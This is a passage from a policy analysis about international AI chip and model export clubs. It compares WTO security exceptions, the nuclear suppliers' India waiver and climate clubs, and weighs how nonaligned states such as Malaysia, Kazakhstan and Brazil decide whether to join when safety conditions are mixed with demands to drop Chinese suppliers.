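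The Office of the US Trade Representative rejected the rulings and said that the WTO cannot review national security at all (USTR 2022). The United States then announced an appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases because the United States blocks the appointment of its members. The appeal put the disputes on hold indefinitely, according to *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*. The United States has since blocked the selection process for the 100th time (Law360, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

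In March 2026 the Trump administration proposed writing its view into the WTO's rules, so that when a member invoked essential security, adjudicators could only note that it had. The American argument has some force, since no government will give up a measure it thinks vital to its defence just because three panellists in Geneva disagree. But the proposal would remove the only outside check on relabelling, so a government could justify the steel duties, a chip licence and a ban on foreign homework software simply by calling them "security".

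*The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) notes that the Biden administration paired a similar proposal with a remedy. A country that lost trade to a security measure could seek "rebalancing" without asking anyone to judge the measure. For example, Malaysia might win trade concessions for lost data centre business while the US kept its chip rule. It is unclear whether the Trump administration still accepts that idea. According to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*, WTO members made no decision on any reform at their October meeting.

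### Goods rules and AI services

These rules fit chips reasonably well. The GATT generally prohibits export restrictions, including those imposed through licences, and its rule of equal treatment covers goods destined for different countries. The United States would probably need Article XXI to defend the licences for Brazil and the other four listed countries. It could cite the article's wording on supplying a military establishment "directly or indirectly" for chips that would end up serving the Chinese army. For chips in a data centre that picks videos for TikTok users, it would have to argue that rivalry with China is an emergency, and the 2019 panel required something much more serious than economic competition.

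Access to a model over the internet is normally a service, so it falls under the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). GATS has almost the same security exception as the WTO's goods treaty, but adds a duty to inform other members of such measures as fully as possible. Governments have fewer obligations under GATS, because they promise open markets only in the sectors they have listed, and many drew up their lists in the 1990s. The treaty also mainly protects foreign suppliers. When the US Commerce Department cut off Fable 5 in June, the supplier was American and the foreigners were customers, so if a Canadian hospital lost access, its government would have had trouble finding an obligation that Washington had broken.

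An open-weight model is harder still to classify, since a user downloads it once and then owns a working copy, much like a physical product. WTO members are not close to settling such questions. Their agreement not to charge duties on electronic transmissions has lapsed, and Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that the United States criticised the WTO's head merely for accepting the deposit of a new e-commerce agreement among some members.

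Trade law also has little that applies to a government that promotes one set of products abroad without restricting another. American export packages cannot include Chinese models, for example, but a Chinese company can still sell to the same buyer. Trade law is therefore useful to AI clubs for thinking about pretexts, but it provides few rulings that anyone could enforce.

### The Indian exemption

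Nuclear suppliers faced a similar choice between applying a common rule and accommodating a valued partner. Seven governments formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's first nuclear test in 1974, to agree on what they would export and to whom. From 1992 the group's main rule was *full-scope safeguards*, which required a country buying a reactor to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all its nuclear activities, not just the plant it was buying. The rule was not perfectly neutral, because it exempted the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967, including the United States and China, but every other country's access depended on its conduct.

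India could not meet the Nuclear Suppliers Group's condition that buyers accept international inspection of all their nuclear sites. It had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), tested weapons again in 1998 and would not open its military sites to inspectors. In September 2008 the group nevertheless agreed to an American proposal to let members supply India's civilian nuclear plants. China, a member, joined the consensus.

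*Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) gives mostly safety and security reasons for the waiver. India had promised to separate its civilian and military nuclear facilities, put the civilian ones under IAEA inspection, control its exports, refrain from spreading enrichment technology and continue its pause in nuclear testing. The text also mentions India's energy needs. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh welcomed the decision as the end of a "technology denial regime" and a recognition of India's record (*Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, 2008).

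Those were real commitments, and they brought inspectors into plants they might not otherwise have entered. But the group exempted India by name instead of offering the same treatment to any country that made the same promises. Pakistan, which also had nuclear weapons and had not signed the treaty, got no such offer. Squassoni (2008), in *Missed Opportunity*, thought the group had given in to enormous pressure from President Bush and seriously damaged nonproliferation. A commentary in Pakistan's Daily Times said Washington wanted the exemption to build up India against China. The newspaper is hardly neutral, but its explanation is difficult to rule out because the rule was changed for one named country.

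China soon used the precedent. On joining the group in 2004, it had indicated that it would build no power reactors in Pakistan beyond the two it had already agreed to. By 2010 it was preparing to build two more and implied that the old deal covered them. Hibbs (2011), in *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG*, reports that the other members had no common response, and that China and Pakistan saw the Indian exemption as a "game changer". China had sold reactors to Pakistan before and might well have sold these anyway, but the exemption meant that the United States could object less convincingly.

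The Nuclear Suppliers Group had 46 members in 2011, one more than in 2008, and India itself wanted to join. Its guidelines remained in use. By Buchanan and Keohane's standards, the group still provided a benefit that no other body did, but it had lost some of its integrity, and with it some of its ability to restrain members that wanted their own exceptions. *The Future of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs, 2011) describes a workshop where 75 experts, many of them officials from member governments, could not agree whether India was a "singular exception" or the start of a new policy.

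An AI club could get into the same position by excusing an ally's model from a test that Chinese models had to pass. Commerce has already made exceptions for named parties, such as the trusted partners it allowed to use Mythos 5. Hibbs and two colleagues urged the nuclear group to set criteria that other countries without full-scope safeguards could meet to qualify for civilian nuclear trade. The group was still disputing criteria, this time for membership, when it met in Seoul in June 2016 and India hoped to join. Akram (2016), a former Pakistani ambassador, writes in *The NSG after Seoul* that China and 11 other countries insisted on discussing criteria first, and that the meeting ended without considering India's bid.

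## How mixed conditions change the choice of nonaligned states

A government that doubts a club's right to make rules can still join to get chips, while one that respects the club may stay out because membership is too burdensome. Economists have studied this kind of choice closely in climate policy, where countries also decide whether to accept a common rule.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Climate agreements are hard to sustain because a country benefits from other countries' emission cuts even if it makes none itself. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) uses a simple model to show how strong this incentive to free-ride is. In the model, a country that considers only its own interests charges its polluters only for the damage they do at home. Ten equal countries would each set their carbon price at 10% of the level that would be best for all of them. With national economies of their actual sizes,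 the average would be about 12% of that level.

Voluntary coalitions do little better in the model. As more countries join, the members agree on a higher carbon price, and each has more to gain by leaving and letting the others pay it. If the countries are identical, only groups of two or three are stable.

Nordhaus's solution is to penalise outsiders. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 a ton, and put a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from nonmembers. He calculates that a fairly low tariff would persuade many countries to join, as long as the agreed carbon price was no higher than $50 a ton.

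An AI club would rely mainly on access to chips and models instead of tariffs, but a state would still compare being a member with staying outside. Some of the benefits would again reach outsiders. If members kept a dangerous model off the market, people in other countries would be safer too, so that benefit would give no state a reason to join. Early warnings about flaws would be a reason to join if only members received them.

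### When a state joins

A state that weighs only its own costs and benefits joins if

A + S − K − X − pL > O

- A is the value of access to chips, models and cloud services.
- S is the value of credible safety that the state would not get as an outsider.
- K is the cost of complying with the tests and security rules.
- X is the cost of dropping Chinese suppliers, including any retaliation from Beijing.
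- p is the chance of losing access later, and L is the loss if that happens.
- O is the value of the best alternative, such as a Chinese package.

The figures below are invented. They compare a club that has only safety terms with one that also makes members drop Chinese suppliers. The alternative is worth 5 in every case.

| Terms and type of state | A | S | K | X | p | L | Total | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
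| Safety-only terms | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 10 | 10.5 | Yes |
| Mixed terms | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.15 | 10 | 4.5 | No |
| Mixed terms, few Chinese suppliers | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 10 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Mixed terms, access worth more | 16 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.15 | 10 | 10.5 | Yes |

The safety a club offers is worth less to a nonaligned state under mixed conditions, because the state has less reason to trust the club's tests if the club is also trying to weaken a rival. The state is also more likely to lose access. A club with only safety conditions could cut off its chips for failing a safety test, but a club with mixed conditions could also do so for signing an agreement with Beijing.

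Mixing the terms lowers the value of joining by six points, four of them because of the supplier condition. The club could still win the state over without dropping that condition. If it cut the chance of losing access from 15% to below 10%, the value of joining would rise above 5, the value of staying out. The state would also join if the club used tariffs or slower licensing to reduce the value of staying out to 4, though probably with some resentment.

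Mixed terms therefore attract states that have few Chinese suppliers or badly need access, and put off those that have many Chinese suppliers and a decent alternative. This is awkward for a safety club, because a common test would be most useful in countries that use both American and Chinese systems.

The formula simplifies a lot. Within one state, the finance ministry may want cheap Huawei servers while the army wants American ones. X may be negative for a state that fears China, because that state would like its neighbours to drop Chinese suppliers too. If a club does not enforce exclusive membership, a state can join and still keep most of its alternative.

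### The cost of unreliable supply

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the American order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed that the risk of losing access was real. Businesses that had built the company's models into their work had to stop mid-task and usually had no contractual remedy.

Even a small yearly risk adds up for a buyer that plans several years ahead. If the 5% and 15% in the example were yearly chances, the chances of at least one cut-off in five years would be

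1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.56

How much a state loses depends on what it has bought. A closed model can be cut off, while chips already in a data centre keep running, even if the owner cannot get more. A downloaded open-weight model also keeps running, but Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China could restrict future models, so even a state that has downloaded one could be left with an outdated model.

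Alignment conditions can make the loss larger as well as more likely. A hospital that keeps a Chinese open-weight model in reserve can continue, perhaps less well, if an American provider withdraws. If the hospital had to give up the Chinese model to get the American one, it would have no fallback. In the example, raising L from 10 to 14 would lower the total for mixed terms from 4.5 to 3.9.

But removing alignment conditions would not make supply reliable. The June order cut off allies along with everyone else, so a state that had dropped every Chinese supplier would have lost the models on the same evening. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite research by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on how states use control of global networks to coerce others. They conclude that such coercion encourages other states to leave those networks, and that repeated coercion makes them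 leave faster. Europe, Russia and China, for example, together spent tens of billions of dollars on alternatives to GPS.

### India and Qatar gave up little

India signed the Pax Silica Declaration in February 2026, but it had restricted many Chinese suppliers years earlier for its own reasons. In June 2020, after a deadly border clash with Chinese troops, it banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps, which the government called prejudicial to India's sovereignty and security. The following year it left the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G trials. An American condition against Chinese telecoms equipment would therefore have required little change in Indian policy.

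India has not rejected Chinese AI altogether. In January 2025 its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would host DeepSeek's open-weight models on Indian servers, which would address privacy concerns. Indian ministers still call their foreign policy "strategic autonomy", and that description is consistent with the Pax Silica text.

Qatar also seems to have lost little Chinese business. The announced terms of its November chip deal do not require it to drop Chinese suppliers, and its state energy company has a 27-year contract, signed in 2022, to sell gas to China's Sinopec. Neither country is a good test of whether alignment terms deter states, because India had already accepted much of the loss and Qatar has not publicly had to.

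### Why the UAE changed its answer

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a better test because it has twice faced American concerns about Huawei. In 2021 it was negotiating to buy 50 American F-35 fighter jets, and American officials worried that Huawei's role in its telephone networks could expose the aircraft's secrets. That December the UAE ordered 80 French Rafale fighters, and eleven days later it suspended the F-35 talks. A UAE official blamed technical requirements, "sovereign operational restrictions" and the balance of costs and benefits.

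When the United States grew suspicious of the Abu Dhabi company G42 two years later, G42 gave up its Chinese hardware. The available alternatives probably explain much of the difference. France could sell the UAE a very good fighter jet, but no French company could sell it a substitute for Nvidia's best chips. The burden of complying was also limited, since it fell mainly on one company. The UAE's telephone companies had built their 5G networks partly with Huawei equipment, and no announced term of the later chip agreement requires them to remove it.

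The UAE accepted this bargain without enthusiasm for blocs. In December 2021, Anwar Gargash, a diplomatic adviser to its president, warned that a new cold war would harm small states that could not influence it.

### Kazakhstan joined both sides

Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, China's AI organisation. The day after his government signed WAICO's founding agreement, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told a Shanghai conference that no country should remain "only a consumer of artificial intelligence". The country's foreign-policy concept calls for mutually beneficial relations with any state of practical interest to it, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026).

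*Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains what the country needs from American suppliers. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. The government also plans a $10 billion site with 100,000 more advanced chips. Developers built its two flagship Kazakh-language models on parameters published by Meta, an American company. But Alekeyev (2026) notes in *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* that another national model, AlemLLM, came from a partnership with the Chinese company 01.AI.

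Kazakhstan can offer uranium in return. According to The Times of Central Asia, the country accounted for about 40% of the world's mined uranium in 2025 and 28% of the uranium delivered to American nuclear power companies. Reuters reported that Washington hoped to deprive China of resources by making countries choose sides. If so, expelling a large supplier of minerals would seem to work against that aim.

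Kazakhstan has so far joined Pax Silica without having to choose between the American and Chinese coalitions. The American draft letter against belonging to both would change that, but Alekeyev wrote in November that Washington had not sent it and that Kazakhstan had not commented publicly. If Kazakhstan had to choose, its planned data centre would be a strong reason to stay with Washington, since Chinese companies probably could not replace so many advanced chips, but its long border and large trade with China would be strong reasons to leave.

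### Malaysia accepts some conditions and resists others

In May 2024 Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim offered Malaysia as the "most neutral and non-aligned" place to make semiconductors. On 19 May 2025 Deputy Communications Minister Teo Nie Ching announced that Malaysia would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI processors by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks the next day without giving a reason, and the trade ministry said the project was private and that the government had neither developed nor endorsed it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had warned six days before her announcement that using Ascend chips could break American export rules, so fear of penalties is a likely explanation for the withdrawal.

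Malaysia has been more willing to accept security conditions. In July 2025 it began requiring permits for the export and transit of advanced American AI chips, which helps prevent diversion without making anyone drop a Chinese supplier.

A trade agreement Malaysia signed with the United States that October went much further. If Washington restricts imports from another country to protect its economic or national security, Malaysia must adopt a measure with equivalent effect or agree on a timetable for one. The Malaysian trade ministry said this would apply only to concerns that both countries shared. China's commerce ministry still expressed "grave concerns" the following month.

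Malaysia's signature is informative even if the clause never takes effect, because the country agreed to something much closer to an alignment condition than anything in the Pax Silica Declaration. The deal kept the American tariff on most Malaysian goods at 19% and exempted others. Nordhaus's club would work in roughly the same way, since the threat of tariffs would make staying out more expensive.

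Yet Malaysia later joined WAICO, and Anwar still welcomes Chinese investment. He seems willing to accept American rules about American chips, and to sign broader promises under enough pressure, while keeping as many Chinese partners as he can.

### Indonesia, Brazil and Kenya

Indonesia's president, Prabowo Subianto, likes to say that a thousand friends are too few and one enemy is too many, and his government has acted accordingly. In January 2025 it joined the BRICS group, which includes China and Russia. That July it agreed to cooperate with the United States on export controls and investment security, and in 2026 it joined WAICO. It has been discussing secure exports with the United States since the November chip rule, but it has not signed the Pax Silica Declaration.

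Brazil has been blunter. After visiting Huawei's research centre in Shanghai in April 2023, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva said that nobody would stop Brazil from improving its relationship with China. Brazil later became a founding member of WAICO. But Brazil's main problem with the November rule is the delay that licences could cause.

Kenya's president, William Ruto, said in 2024 that his country was facing neither West nor East but forward. Huawei had won the contract for a national data centre at Konza, south of Nairobi, in 2019, with Chinese finance. In May 2024, Microsoft and G42 announced plans for a $1 billion data centre in Kenya powered by geothermal energy, and a month later the United States made Kenya a major non-NATO ally. For a country in Kenya's position, dropping a Chinese supplier may mean losing a lender as well as a manufacturer, and an American offer that replaced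 only the equipment would not make up for the lost financing.

### What surveys say about choosing sides

Surveys can show how people feel about taking a side before their government has to. For *The State of Southeast Asia*, Lin, Martinus and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,008 officials, researchers, business people, journalists and others online between 5 January and 20 February 2026. Asked which power the region should join if it had to choose, 52.0% picked China and 48.0% the United States. According to Malay Mail (2026), China had led by 50.5% to 49.5% in 2024, and the United States by 52.3% to 47.7% in 2025.

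The respondents were opinion-makers rather than the general public, and they were not a random sample. The researchers also gave each country equal weight, so about 66 people from Timor-Leste counted as much as 236 from Indonesia. Timor-Leste first entered the regional average in 2026, but this did not cause the reversal, because China's share would have been 51.4% without it.

The country figures are more mixed than a common reading of the result, expressed in the title of CFR's *The U.S. Is Pushing Southeast Asia Toward China* (2026). China's share rose in five countries, including a rise from 47.1% to 66.3% in Singapore, and fell by up to four points in the other six. It was highest in Indonesia, at 80.1%, and lowest in the Philippines, at 23.2%.

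The survey answers also poorly predict which club a country joins. About two thirds of Singaporean respondents chose China, yet Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica. Most Vietnamese respondents chose the United States, yet Vietnam joined WAICO. Their governments were weighing specific benefits and obligations, while the survey asked only for a general choice between two powers and did not mention AI.

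More respondents trusted the United States (44.0%) than China (39.8%), so many who chose China were probably thinking about trade or geography rather than trust. Among people who expected their country's relations with Washington to improve, 43.4% said that its use of sanctions, tariffs and other trade measures could most damage their good opinion of it. Interference in domestic affairs was the most common answer to the equivalent question about China, at 30.3%. Fulcrum's *A Harder Balance to Keep in Southeast Asia* suggests that American unpredictability on trade and an increasingly transactional approach to partners may explain the regional result. These complaints are about reliability at least as much as about being told to take a side.

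Most respondents would rather avoid the choice. When asked how the region should respond to pressure from the two powers, 55.2% wanted to make ASEAN, the regional association, stronger and more united.

African surveys suggest a similar preference for dealing with both powers. Afrobarometer, a research network, interviewed about 48,000 citizens in 34 countries between 2019 and 2021. On average, 63% thought China's influence on their country was positive and 60% thought American influence was, so at least 23% approved of both. The interviews predate most of the AI rivalry, and nobody had to choose between the two, so the results show goodwill towards both powers rather than a refusal to pick one.

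### Which objections are about alignment

Governments have reason to present objections about price as a refusal to take sides, because that sounds better than saying Huawei is cheaper. But a club that removed its alignment conditions would address only some of their objections.

| Objection | Example | Part of the formula | Would neutral terms help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a side | Malaysia will not turn away Chinese investors | X | Yes |
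| Price and finance | Kenya's Konza data centre came with Chinese finance | A and O | No |
| Sovereignty | The Philippines refused to let American law apply in an industrial zone | K | Only if the rules respected local law |
| Unreliable supply | Kazakhstan's first supercomputer had to wait for a licence | p and L | Partly |
| Lack of evidence | Malaysia asked for names and shipping manifests | S | Yes, if the club published its evidence |

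The November chip rule helps to separate these objections. Breaking with China would not lift the country licences, so governments that complain about them are mostly objecting to delay, evidence and unequal treatment. If Washington also demanded that these governments drop Chinese suppliers, and they objected much more strongly, that would suggest more strongly that alignment was the problem.

### Evidence that access matters more than motives

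Many governments have accepted terms that openly targeted Chinese suppliers instead of applying a neutral safety test. In 2020 the US State Department promoted the Clean Network, a campaign to keep Huawei and other Chinese companies out of telephone networks, cloud services and undersea cables. By the end of that year, the department counted more than 50 countries as members. Cambodia, one of China's closest partners in Southeast Asia, signed a trade agreement with the United States on the same day that Malaysia signed one, and both agreements have similar clauses on matching American restrictions.

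This is serious evidence that a club can attract members even when its motives are mixed. A government that needs chips or an export market can accept a condition even if it dislikes the reason for it. The UAE rejected one American offer and accepted another, and it seems to have cared more about what it would get and what else it could buy than about American motives.

But states that sign do not always do what they promised. Many Clean Network members were American allies that were already restricting Huawei. Brazil endorsed the campaign's principles in November 2020 under President Jair Bolsonaro. A year later, still under Bolsonaro, it held a 5G auction that let telephone companies keep buying Huawei equipment for their commercial networks. Endorsing the principles could please Washington, but replacing the equipment would have cost Brazil's telephone companies a great deal of money.

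This kind of membership would be a particular problem for a safety club, which needs members to report accidents and look hard for faults in systems they would like to use. A state that joined only for the chips has little reason to do either beyond the minimum required to keep receiving them.

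## Ways to keep safety and alignment conditions apart

A club of countries could assess an AI system's safety separately from members' use of Chinese suppliers, so that a government could pass the safety tests without first deciding what to do about Huawei. Telecoms regulators have the most experience with this problem. Some have banned Huawei by name, and others have written general criteria that Huawei does not meet.

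### Huawei by name and by description

The United States restricts telecoms equipment by naming the company, so Huawei cannot escape the restrictions by fixing its software. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying equipment from Huawei and ZTE. It later paid small telephone companies to remove the equipment from those companies that they already had. Since November 2022 the telecoms regulator has refused to approve new Huawei network equipment.

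European governments took a different approach in January 2020, when they agreed on a "5G toolbox" of recommended measures, including assessing each supplier's risk and keeping high-risk suppliers out of the most sensitive parts of the network. The criteria covered a supplier's links to its government, the legal checks on that government, the company's ownership, its ability to deliver, and the quality of its products and security practices. The criteria named no country, but Huawei could improve its engineering much more easily than it could meet the criterion on legal checks, because China lacks independent courts.

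The toolbox was not legally binding, as BISI's *EU’s Evolving Governance of High-Risk Telecom Technology* points out. In June 2023 the European Commission found that 24 of the 27 member states had passed or were preparing laws to restrict risky suppliers, but only 10 had imposed restrictions. The Commission then endorsed the concerns about Huawei and ZTE, naming both companies, and urged the remaining states to act.

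### The 2026 revision

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would make it compulsory to phase out high-risk suppliers from key parts of 5G networks (Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 European Commission proposes mandatory phase out* (2026)). Armangau (2026) reports that the draft also covers data centres and cloud services. The draft names no company, though officials admit that concerns about Chinese companies, notably Huawei, led to it.

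Under the draft, the Commission or any three member states could request an EU-wide risk assessment to identify the most important equipment, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). The Commission could also designate whole countries as cybersecurity concerns. The law firm CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism* lists grounds including a country's rules on reporting software flaws, a lack of legal remedies, and state support for hackers. Suppliers controlled from a designated country, or by its nationals, would generally count as high-risk. Mobile operators would have at most 36 months to remove those suppliers' components from key equipment. Companies that ignored the ban could face fines of up to 7% of turnover (Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026)).

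In late November, EU governments reportedly dropped the power to designate countries as cyber security risks because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. They kept the power to ban individual companies' equipment, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*. The European Parliament still has a say, and Dutch member Bart Groothuis has criticised the decision for not naming high-risk adversaries.

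### What neutral wording changed

The neutral wording made little practical difference to Huawei. It lost business in European countries whose governments used their powers, much as it had in the United States, though more slowly. It kept its contracts in the other countries because the toolbox was voluntary, not because the wording was neutral. There is no prominent case of a government using the criteria against a 5G supplier from outside China, but there were few such suppliers, mainly Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung.

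China's trade promotion agency also objected in July, saying the draft went beyond what security required and conflicted with WTO rules (Global Times' *Chinese businesses warn EU's proposed cybersecurity and industrial bills violate WTO rules* (2026)). Another CMS analysis, *Building on shaky foundations*, calls the criteria for designating countries "expressly geopolitical".

The wording mattered more to Huawei's customers, because courts can review whether a decision meets general criteria. When Estonia refused to let the telephone company Elisa use Huawei equipment, Elisa challenged the decision. In a non-binding opinion in March 2026, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, an adviser to the EU's highest court, accepted that governments may exclude a risky manufacturer, but not on "general suspicion". They must assess how the operator would use the equipment and what could go wrong (Court of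 Justice of the European Union (2026), in *Advocate General Ćapeta*). In June a Danish court ordered the state to pay the operator TDC NET $12 million because the removal of its Huawei equipment had gone beyond regulation (Xu (2026), in *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*).

Huawei had less luck in America. It sued over the ban on federal purchases, and a judge dismissed the case in 2020.

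Governments dropped the designation of countries to avoid retaliation, but the change may still make the European rules fairer. Assessing companies one at a time is closer to what Ćapeta wants. However, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would measure the success of its supply-chain rules partly by a 25% fall in dependence on high-risk suppliers. Officials could meet that target without making anyone safer, because it measures who made the equipment, not how much sabotage or data theft occurs.

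### An example from Brazil

Suppose a Brazilian company wants 2,000 advanced American chips for a data centre in Fortaleza. Its servers already connect to the internet through Huawei switches, and it has no large Chinese customers. The company needs a licence under the November chip rule just because it is in Brazil. Officials decide case by case, so they could count the switches against the company without telling it.

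The switches could copy data or fail on command, and Huawei's engineers might look around when they log in to make repairs. The operator can reduce these risks by encrypting data before it reaches the switches, forbidding remote maintenance, and keeping spares from another manufacturer.

There are at least four ways for an exporting government to deal with those risks without making the company choose a side.

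| Design | Who decides | Evidence | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tracks | Licensing officials decide on basic access, trade officials on extras | A security audit and model tests for basic access, a list of suppliers for extras | The buyer loses only what that track offers |
| Open criteria | A technical agency | Laboratory tests, source code and control of updates | The supplier gets a list of faults and may reapply |
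| Outside evaluator | Foreign institutes make the finding, and the exporter issues the licence | Inspections and repeated tests | The operator gets a deadline, then a new inspection |
| Reasons, expiry and appeal | Officials, then an independent panel or court | A written case file | A refusal lapses unless officials renew it |

### Separate tracks

With separate tracks, the exporting government publishes what a buyer gets for meeting safety and security terms alone, whoever its other suppliers are. For example, an operator that passes an audit and runs only models that have passed the required tests might be allowed to buy 2,000 chips a year. The government can still reward buyers for dropping Chinese equipment, but only with extras such as cheap loans or more chips. The company in Fortaleza could get its chips once auditors had checked its encryption and customer records, and then decide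 whether an American loan was worth the price of new switches.

Brazil's 2021 5G auction had a similar split. It left telephone companies free to use Huawei but required a separate, more secure network for the federal government, with corporate governance rules that Huawei was unlikely to meet.

The exporting government could easily cheat by setting basic access at only 50 chips, or by approving aligned buyers in a week and making everyone else wait a year. Publishing the quantity and setting a deadline for decisions would make this harder. Buyers could also cheat by passing the audit and then renting the chips to an undisclosed customer, so auditors would have to return.

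### Criteria any supplier can try to meet

Under open criteria, a technical agency publishes what a network switch must do and tests any manufacturer's product against the same list, so even Huawei can qualify.

The European draft contains a weak version of this. A supplier from a designated country could get an exemption by giving clear evidence that it had dealt with the non-technical risks and that its government could not exert undue influence. CMS expects few suppliers to qualify, and it is hard to imagine what evidence a Chinese company could offer about its own government.

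A better criterion would be how much harm a supplier could do if its government ordered it to. If the operator in Fortaleza encrypts its traffic, controls every software update and keeps spare switches, even a fully obedient Huawei could do fairly little harm. The same Huawei switch might then be approved for carrying encrypted data but rejected for a job that involved holding the passwords. An American switch with the same weaknesses would also be rejected for that job.

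A supplier could evade the criteria by submitting a product that meets them and changing it in a later update, or by selling through a foreign brand. Governments could evade them by adding a requirement that only Chinese companies fail, though the five tests described earlier would usually expose that.

### An evaluator outside either bloc

If American officials inspected the Fortaleza site, Brazil might suspect them of looking for reasons to help Cisco. If Brazilian officials inspected it, Washington might suspect them of going easy on a local company. An institute from a third country could make the finding instead, if its tests met the requirements set out earlier for a neutral evaluation.

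Few capable institutes are really outside both blocs, since Singapore and India have signed the Pax Silica Declaration. A mixed panel is probably more realistic, with members drawn by lot so that neither side can pick a lenient one. The exporter would keep the final decision on the licence but would have to explain any departure from the panel's finding.

Evaluators also need checking. In the part of the draft on cybersecurity certificates, the European Commission proposes that at least two other member states and the Commission itself review each national authority every five years. They would check, among other things, that the staff who issue certificates work independently of those who supervise them. CAISI, which both tests and promotes American AI, would benefit from a similar review.

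An operator could still show inspectors one building and put its chips in another, so the panel would need to compare the chips it counted with the manufacturer's sales records. The panel would also miss anything that could be found only through secret intelligence, unless governments shared that intelligence.

### Reasons, expiry dates and appeal

Each government could adopt the last design on its own. A Lithuanian case shows why it is useful. Lithuania's government can exclude companies from public contracts on security grounds, and it excluded a company, Autovici, from a tender to supply cars because of its links to foreign entities. In September 2026 another Advocate General, Andrea Biondi, accepted such exclusions in principle but said that each one needs an individual assessment, stated reasons and a way to challenge it in court (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Avocat général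 Biondi* (2026)).

By that standard, officials refusing chips to Fortaleza would have to name a specific risk, for example that Huawei engineers in Shenzhen can log in to the switches, instead of just citing "security concerns". The operator could then cancel the maintenance contract and apply again, or show an appeal panel that no such access existed. The refusal would lapse after, say, eighteen months unless officials produced current evidence.

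Some of the evidence will be secret. British and Canadian courts let a security-cleared lawyer see such evidence on behalf of the person affected, which is imperfect but better than nothing. The United States would have to do more, because its law exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review.

Officials could defeat this design by classifying everything or by copying the old reasons into each renewal. Requiring the panel to approve any second renewal would at least make officials defend the decision to someone new. The other three designs depend on this one, because a buyer that isn't given a reason cannot tell which track or criterion it failed.

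### What published proposals would require

Researchers have proposed several conditional-access schemes, which differ mainly in who has to meet the conditions. None of the main conditions requires dropping Chinese suppliers.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes applying the conditions to states. Members of his Secure Chips Agreement would not export large quantities of the best chips to any country that had not met the safeguards of a new international AI agency. A country that failed could be reassessed once it complied. The threat of losing access would remain effective because chips become outdated quickly and are hard to stockpile.

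This is a safety condition in form, but a well-run data centre in Fortaleza could lose its chips because Brazil had failed to regulate advanced AI properly. Belfield also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, at least partly because China objects to the chip controls and Western countries fear espionage. He acknowledges that critics may see an unfair divide like the one between nuclear and non-nuclear states. He expects some people to call the agreement hostile to China, and replies that it would offer China a way back, whereas the existing controls simply cut it off.

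The order of his phases is a bigger worry, because a government could stop after the third and have only tighter export controls. A chip registry, audits and on-chip tracking would come first, and access would depend on safety only in the fourth and last phase.

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) also proposes a group that starts with the United States and its allies. Members would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and prevent outsiders from undercutting these efforts. The duty to regulate is a safety condition, and it is unusual and valuable because the leading countries would impose it on themselves. The duty to restrain outsiders could easily become an alignment condition if members judged outsiders by their alliances instead of their conduct.

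*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a security condition for chip sellers and owners. Under its plan for "compute security", governments would monitor shipments, keep inventories and use location features on the chips to stop smuggling to "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. The paper deals with rivalry between great powers separately, through the threat that each could sabotage the other's bid for dominance. China could therefore also have an interest in tracking chips. The operator in Fortaleza would have to prove where its chips were but could keep its switches, though Brazil might reasonably ask who else received the location data.

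*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini et al., 2026) proposes tying market access to verifiable safety. The condition would apply to whoever wants to sell an AI system, so it suits models better than data centres. A large market such as the EU or India could impose it on both American and Chinese developers without controlling any chips.

### What separation would cost

American officials could object that separate tracks give away leverage, because a country that can get chips on safety terms has less reason to drop Huawei. The invented figures from the previous section show when that is true. Mixed terms were worth 4.5 to a state with many Chinese suppliers, against 5 for staying out, so it refused them. Now suppose the club splits its offer in half, with access worth 5 for meeting the safety terms and another 5 for dropping Chinese suppliers. Each half is also worth 5 to lose. The state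 values the tests at 2 again because it trusts them more, and only the second half carries the higher risk of a political cut-off:

Safety half: 5 + 2 − 1 − (0.05 × 5) = 5.75

Supplier half: 5 − 4 − (0.15 × 5) = 0.25

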